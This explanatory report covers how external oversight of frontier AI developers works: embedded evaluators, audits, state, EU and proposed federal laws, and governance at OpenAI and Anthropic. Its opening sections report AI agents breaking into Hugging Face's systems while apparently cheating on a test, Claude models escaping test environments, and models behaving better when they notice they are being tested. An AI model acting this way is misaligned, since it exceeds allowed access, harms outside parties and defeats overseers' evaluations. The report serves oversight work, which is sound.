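# External oversight of AI developers: how new labs and safety bodies set it up

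## What external oversight is and what it can do

External oversight of an AI developer is review by people whom the company does not employ and cannot remove at will, and who have some power to see its work, publish what they find or decide what it does. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. They include companies that substantially extend an existing frontier model as well as those that train one from scratch.

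External oversight of AI developers is a recent practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists its evaluations alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and the earliest entry, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dates from March 2023. For most of the time since, outside testers typically got a model shortly before its release, tested it and wrote up the results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies.

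A series of accidents that summer prompted the change. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. OpenAI had not intended the break-in, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found model activity outside the boundaries of their tests, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an Australian government website among the targets in the admissions that followed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated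 the Hugging Face case, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to bring evaluators inside their companies. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of loss of control.

### Who does the watching

The groups that oversee a developer's safety work differ mostly in who can dismiss them. An internal safety team consists of employees. They usually know the systems better than any outsider, but management sets their budget and can reassign them. A safety body is a committee, council, board or trust that oversees a developer's safety decisions. Its members may be directors, outsiders or both, so whether it counts as external depends on who appoints them and can dismiss them.

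A government regulator takes its authority from statute and can act without the company's consent. Not every government body that tests models is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test OpenAI's models, but under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary. In that role, the two institutes are closer to publicly funded evaluators than to regulators.

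An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices (OpenAI says "assessor"). An embedded evaluator does this with staff who work inside the developer, with access meant to approach an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a clear example, in which six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four such arrangements on 16 November 2026. How close these come to employee-level access is disputed. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)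 pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic likens its scheme to bank supervision because bank regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give outsiders a desk and a laptop inside the company, but they differ in authority, since a bank can't refuse its examiners and Anthropic could have refused METR.

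An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, says that evaluations described as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, acknowledges that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities do not yet exist. So most of what newspapers call an AI audit is evaluation. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement, six technology companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company can keep that promise without undergoing an audit in the strict sense.

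### Four powers, and how they come apart

An outsider can have the power to access a company's models, documents and staff, to publish findings, to give advice that the company must reply to, and to decide whether to block a release or remove directors. These powers usually don't come together, though people tend to talk about oversight as if they did.

An external evaluator can have extensive access to a model but still need the developer's approval to publish its findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the model's unedited written reasoning). METR's post opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. This was ordinary practice, as the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*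 (2025) require written approval before any publication and make even the contract's terms confidential.

Conversely, an evaluator can be free to publish but have no inside access. In early 2025 METR evaluated two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek after their release, and it lists both evaluations as "No company involvement". METR could report the results without anyone's approval, but it couldn't see how DeepSeek had trained the models.

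There are degrees in between. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a good deal of internal evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The researchers could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to tell readers so. Readers get a judgement and an honest account of the gaps, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

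The best example of advice is the outside review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Because the experiments were expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods instead of repeating the work. They sent recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI does not say in its account that it was obliged to reply or that the assessors had any say over the release.

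Evaluators lack the power to decide. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers by how much they can see and whether they need approval to publish, and according to Reuters, none of them gets a vote on releases. Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but does not list authority over the company. The closest thing to that authority at Anthropic belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects part of its board. Trustees can vote on directors without having tested a model or published anything about one.

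A lab that advertises "independent oversight" could therefore mean any of these arrangements, which constrain management to very different degrees. An outsider who can only inspect depends on management to act on the findings, but one who can publish them can at least embarrass management if it doesn't act.

### Why anyone wants outsiders

The oldest argument for external oversight is that people judge their own work generously. NTIA said that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than external evaluators, but also that in 2024 internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and internal staff had better access to the relevant material. A 2026 case shows what outside review can add. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic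 had relied on a survey of model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. The review showed readers that the published argument for Anthropic's conclusion was weak, though not that the conclusion was wrong.

Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside such companies to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside evaluator has no launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues also report that pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is some evidence that external testing changes what developers do.

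Secrecy is probably the hardest of the three problems to deal with without external oversight. A company could in principle hire more sceptical staff or slow down, but it can't publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Somebody the public trusts therefore has to inspect the evidence and report back. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and essential to a risk assessment, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

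One industry group objected to NTIA that forced disclosure of internal assessments would make companies examine themselves less thoroughly, because candour would become dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessments should complement internal teams rather than replace them. Brundage and colleagues agree, but add that auditing takes money and time, so if only careful companies submit to it, they carry a burden that careless rivals avoid. The industry group's objection is an argument for letting evaluators see more than the public does. The uneven burden is a more serious problem for a new lab, which will feel it early.

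### What evaluators cannot yet tell anyone

The main limit on external oversight is that the science of evaluation is immature. Evaluators usually give a model questions or staged situations and study what it does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about how a model behaves outside the test. The difficulty grows as systems become more complex. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models as chatbots, which makes those tests a poor guide to agents that act on their own and an even worse one to groups of agents working together.

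Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a July 2025 UK AISI paper that criticised tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The paper found that many of these tests were anecdotal, lacked hypotheses or control conditions, and were prone to exaggerated readings. It compared them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' sign language. Researchers who build these tests reply that a staged scenario shows what a model can do, even if it doesn't show what the model will do in ordinary use. That seems to be a fair defence of the tests, but not of the headlines about them.

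Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Outside evaluators can also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. The voluntary standard it reports against says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

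A bad test result deserves more weight than a good one, because dangerous behaviour in a test shows that the behaviour is possible, while a test that finds none may have been too short, too artificial or too obviously a test. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company itself. Evaluation is still useful. Mallen, for example, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve long-term goals. But the limits of evaluation are a reason for outsiders to examine the company's decisions and records as well as its models.

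### Why the founding of a lab matters

A new lab is a newly founded developer, or a new research division, subsidiary or joint venture of an existing one. When a company is founded, two or three founders and a first investor can write an outside body into its charter within weeks. A few years later, the same change may need the consent of a board, several classes of shareholder and perhaps a large commercial partner. Some of them bought their shares on the understanding that they would have the votes, so giving outsiders the power to remove directors would take away control they had paid for.

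Secrecy also becomes harder to change once a developer is established. By then it has standard contracts, lawyers who defend them and a long list of things it has always treated as confidential. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. A new lab has no standard contract to defend, so it can write its first evaluator contract on different terms.

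Brundage and colleagues make a related argument about the whole industry, that early norms on access and disclosure act as "soft law" and shape what later, formal oversight can realistically demand. Extending this to a single company's habits is a reasonable inference, but it has limits. A founder short of money can't easily refuse an investor who dislikes outside control. A lab without a model has little to inspect, so its early promises require almost nothing of it until the first release. A new division of an existing developer also inherits its parent's shareholders and lawyers from the start.

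The decisions come in a rough order, with the hardest to reverse near the start. A founder has to find out what the law already requires, then choose a legal form and settle who appoints the board. The founder then decides whether to have a safety committee or outside board, and what it may decide. It makes sense to pick evaluators and work out who pays them only after that, and then to negotiate what they can see, which employees they can talk to and what they may publish. Along the way, the founder will run into the reasons companies resist oversight, will want to know whether rivals are likely to follow, and will need a way to check whether the oversight works.

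## Finding out what the law already requires of a new lab

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but only Illinois requires any of them to hire outside reviewers. Its annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A founder who sets up a lab in December 2026 can so comply with all three laws for at least a year without hiring an outside reviewer. The White House Accord, which is not law, goes further.

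### Computing power and revenue

The state laws sort developers by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern.

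Money from investors does not count toward the $500 million revenue threshold, even if a lab raises billions. But Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that California and New York count the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The statute, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controller with it. A subsidiary of a rich technology company could therefore be a large developer from the day it starts its first big training run, while an independent lab with the same model and budget would not be. Whether a joint venture qualifies depends on who controls it.

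Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have light duties. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model. In California, the report covers such things as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) ties disclosure of risk assessments, their results and the involvement of any outside evaluators to the framework that only large developers have to write. So a small developer in California doesn't have to disclose whether an outsider tested its model.

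Small developers have to report critical safety incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. In Illinois, the deadline drops to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

The audit duty in SB 315 applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A developer that exceeds that threshold after 2027 has 90 days before the duty begins. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls, identifies material deviations and makes recommendations.

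The developer hires the auditor, a disputed arrangement, but the law limits its choice. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have appropriate experience, receive all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer. *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a guide from the software vendor Carahsoft, adds that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

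This is an audit in the strict sense, because the auditor checks against a definite standard and does not have to decide whether the models are safe. Wilson Sonsini says the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. A clean report may therefore mean less at a company with a vague framework than at one with a demanding framework, because the auditor has fewer promises to check. The law limits how vague a framework can be by requiring it to address topics that include catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and risks from the developer's internal use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

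Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the higher figure is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the Illinois level. A developer may worry more about customers and journalists reading a bad report than about the fine.

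### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating those who audit AI systems, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither bill requires a developer to hire an auditor or verification organisation.

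According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 allowed an audit to check a system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". It defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. CalMatters' *AB 1405* notes that the bill bars registered auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers among their own employees, and that a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General.

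### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company that offers the model in the EU must then test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with the European system, in which developers disclose information directly to regulators.

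The Act requires testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory does not need independent evaluators if its model is sufficiently similar to another whose safety it has already established, or if it searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. Smaller firms can ask the EU's AI Office for help, but they are not exempt.

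| Law | Who it covers | Outside review | Who may do it | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations; audits only above $500 million annual revenue | Annual compliance audit | Experienced third party with no financial interest in the developer | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
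| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | None; large developers disclose any use of evaluators | Developer's choice | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that audit AI systems | None; rules for audits that developers seek | Verification organisations designated by the state; registered auditors | Signed September 2026 | Under AB 1405, removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
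| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | None | Developer's choice | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | Testing under the Act; independent outside testing under the voluntary code, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

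### The bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on outside review. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under section 112, the director of CAISI would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to retain one. The draft used the familiar $500 million revenue threshold, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

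*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split up because it covered so many subjects that it might have gone to eight House committees. The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. Its thresholds are quite different. A developer above 10^26 operations counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

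Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

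Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No existing American law on frontier AI requires an outsider to judge this, which is much harder than judging whether a company kept its promises.

The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development,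 release or internal use. The organisation would still have no power to make decisions, but the developer's management could no longer ignore it.

The bill's July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the bill then began to change. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

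The length of any federal override of state law is easy to get wrong. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Utah legislator criticises the FRONTIER Act for blocking state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds a three-year limit in the June draft, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no end date.

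Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers. Rebecca Kern, a policy journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, thinks Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting this year's concessions.

A founder should probably plan for the Illinois audit, which is already law. The preparation is unlikely to be wasted if Congress acts. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process by which Illinois can designate federal requirements at least as strict as its own, so that a developer that meets them also satisfies the state.

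### A lab with $3 billion and no revenue

Suppose an independent lab raises $3 billion in 2026. In January 2027 it starts a training run that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in January 2028, having spent $1.5 billion and sold nothing. Its sales pass $50 million at the end of March 2028 and reach $600 million for the year.

The lab becomes a frontier developer in California when it starts the run, so during 2027 it must report critical safety incidents there within 15 days. Illinois's 72-hour deadline applies to frontier developers whatever their revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law covers developers who make their models available in the state, so it will apply to this lab only when the model is released. The lab must also publish its transparency reports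 by the time of release. California's SB 53 sets no fine for a lab this small that skips its report, because the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

The other duties depend on sales. The lab becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 because its 2028 sales were $600 million. All three states then require it to have a safety framework. Illinois also requires it to file a disclosure statement and run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns. The Illinois audit duty begins 90 days later, in early April 2029, about fifteen months after the public began using the model.

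Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would check on the first day of each month whether a lab met the revenue and spending thresholds. This lab would meet both on 1 April 2028. If the bill had become law by mid-2027, the audit duty would begin at the end of June 2028, about nine months earlier than in Illinois but still after the model's release. Before then, the lab would have to disclose how far outsiders had taken part in assessing its model, which California does not require of a lab this size. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers would also apply, since they cover every frontier developer.

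Europe is the exception, because the lab's model was trained with far more than 10^25 operations and the AI Act therefore applies once the lab offers it there, even without paying customers. A lab with no turnover still risks a fine of up to €15 million, since the maximum is either that amount or a share of turnover, whichever is higher. If the lab signs the Code of Practice, it also commits to independent testing, unless one of the exceptions applies. If the founder stays out of Europe or doesn't sign, any outside review before the first release will be voluntary.

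### Should young labs be exempt?

The case for lighter rules is mostly about the burden of compliance. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Obernolte wants oversight to focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that Keith covered that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state. He was talking about differences between states, but the same reasoning applies to audits. Preparing documents and answering an auditor's questions takes staff time, which a company of fifty people can spare less easily than one of five thousand.

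The New York and Illinois laws spare new entrants most of their duties, which reduces the risk that heavy fixed costs would favor the companies that can already pay them. Kern says Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape both laws before they passed, but if the two companies hoped to keep rivals out, the laws do little to help them.

The reply is that risk comes from what a model can do, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has paid for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than while serving a customer. Illinois law reflects this by requiring large developers to address the risks of using their own models internally. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, both of which can happen without a sale. A lab that gives its model away may also have millions of users and no revenue.

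Supporters of exemptions can fairly answer that misuse is less of a concern before release, when a lab has no customers who might misuse its model. But the model could still be stolen or escape, and people could misuse it once the lab releases it, even for free.

The cost argument is strong for a small company that has just crossed the compute threshold, but weak for a lab with $3 billion in the bank. A regulator can tell the two apart by their spending, but not by their revenue. New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in all. The lab in the example would have met that test well before release, but the amendment replaced it with the $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act brings back a spending test, but it doesn't cover the lab either, because a developer must also have $50 million in revenue.

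Computing power is only a rough guide to capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. The FRONTIER Act directs the responsible official to consider such advances, but allows that official only to raise the thresholds.

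## Choosing the legal form and who appoints the board

American law does not require a new lab to have outsiders review its first model before release, so the lab's directors usually decide whether to do so. The lab's legal form determines who chooses those directors, who can remove them, and whether anyone can sue if they ignore the lab's stated mission.

### How each legal form divides power

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so we start with Delaware's rules. In an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders have several rights that the public lacks. They elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and a majority of the votes can usually remove a director. To change the charter, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the votes must approve it. Stockholders can also sue directors who breach their duties, and can inspect formal records such as board minutes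 if they show a proper purpose.

Founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. With 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, the founder can replace any director who sides with an outside evaluator, and investors can't remove the founder even though they have paid for most of the company.

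A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

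This duty is hard to enforce. Only stockholders can sue over it, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. People harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. Courts also defer to any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. The company must report to stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an outsider to check the report. The form therefore does more to protect directors who want to put safety first than to force reluctant ones to do so. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

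When a non-profit controls the company that trains the models, investors can fund the company without getting a say over the non-profit's board, because the non-profit's directors usually choose their own successors. A state attorney general can sue if the non-profit misuses its charitable assets. If a trust holds special shares in the company instead, the trustees elect some of the company's directors and ordinary stockholders elect the others.

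A division of a listed company has no directors of its own. The parent's chief executive picks the division's head and can reorganise the division at any time. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors. If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, it can replace those directors, and under Delaware law they should generally run the subsidiary in the parent's interest.

| Form | Who elects and removes directors | Who can sue | Who can change the arrangement | What the controller can find out |
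|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled company | The founder, with a majority of votes | Stockholders | The board and the founder | Almost everything, as chief executive and director |
| Public benefit corporation | Whoever has most votes | Stockholders, with a minimum holding for suits over the public purpose | The board and a majority of votes, unless the charter requires more | Stockholders can inspect formal records and receive a report on the purpose |
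| Non-profit parent | The non-profit's directors | The state attorney general; in some cases the non-profit's own directors | The non-profit's directors, subject to the attorney general's powers over charitable assets | Whatever its directors' seats and its contracts allow |
| Trust with special shares | Trustees for some seats, other stockholders for the rest | Depends on the trust agreement | Depends on the charter and trust agreement | At Anthropic, advance notice of key board actions |
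| Division of a listed parent | The parent's stockholders elect the parent's board; the division has none | The parent's stockholders | The parent's management | The parent's board can demand information from management |

### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later raised money from investors through a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the authority to do so, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote on the board.

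Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had won the vote but could not run a company whose staff were about to leave. They had also explained very little to the staff or the public. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests that legal control had not kept the non-profit well informed. A new lab can fix this information gap more easily than a lack of staff loyalty, by writing into its charter what management must tell the controlling body and when.

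At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it reorganised its ownership and turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and a right to receive more if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft got about 27%.

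Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, a power that does not depend on its 26% stake. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. On paper, the Foundation is stronger than the old non-profit in one respect, because the attorneys general now have written commitments they can try to enforce.

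The weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so if they overruled the Group's directors, they would mostly be overruling themselves. The attorneys general are more clearly external, since voters elect them and OpenAI can't remove them, but they have many other duties and don't supervise the company day to day.

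The agreement could also change. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. He added that Altman seemed to be effective at getting what he wanted. He was predicting a request, not reporting one, but his prediction shows where the structure is most vulnerable. The Foundation's powers will be a weaker check on the company if the officials who negotiated them agree to relax them when a listing is at stake.

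### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust got its seats

Anthropic designed its trust before the OpenAI crisis. It reasoned that public benefit status lets directors consider the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to stockholders. It intended the trust to change that by letting outsiders choose directors. When it closed a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

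*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed and the company reached certain milestones. The company would also give the trust advance notice of key board actions.

The board later grew to seven members. The trust appointed software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic said Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority. The other three members are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and investor Yasmin Razavi.

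Special shares that elect most of a board predate Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust holds most of the shares that elect about 70% of the directors. Unlike that family, Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing came with a new set of share classes:

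| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose first members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
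| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors |

The Class F share gives the founders control over everything stockholders in general decide. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, as The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can direct the 50.1% and outvote all other ordinary stockholders combined. Yet the seven together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 13% of the company. This estimate uses a share count calculated from the offering price of $83 and the $1.1 trillion valuation that The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives for shares outstanding.

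### Does the trust control the board?

According to HeadTopics, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. The Tech Portal's report that the trust's share elects four directors is true only if this seventh seat is included.

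Suppose the trustees want the board to delay a model that the founders want to release. The trustees can't order the delay or dismiss Dario Amodei, because their only power is over board seats, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace any of their three directors who disagree, which gets them three votes, but a motion needs four if all seven directors vote. If the seventh director favours release, the trustees lose four to three and can't replace that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the motion fails in a three-three tie.

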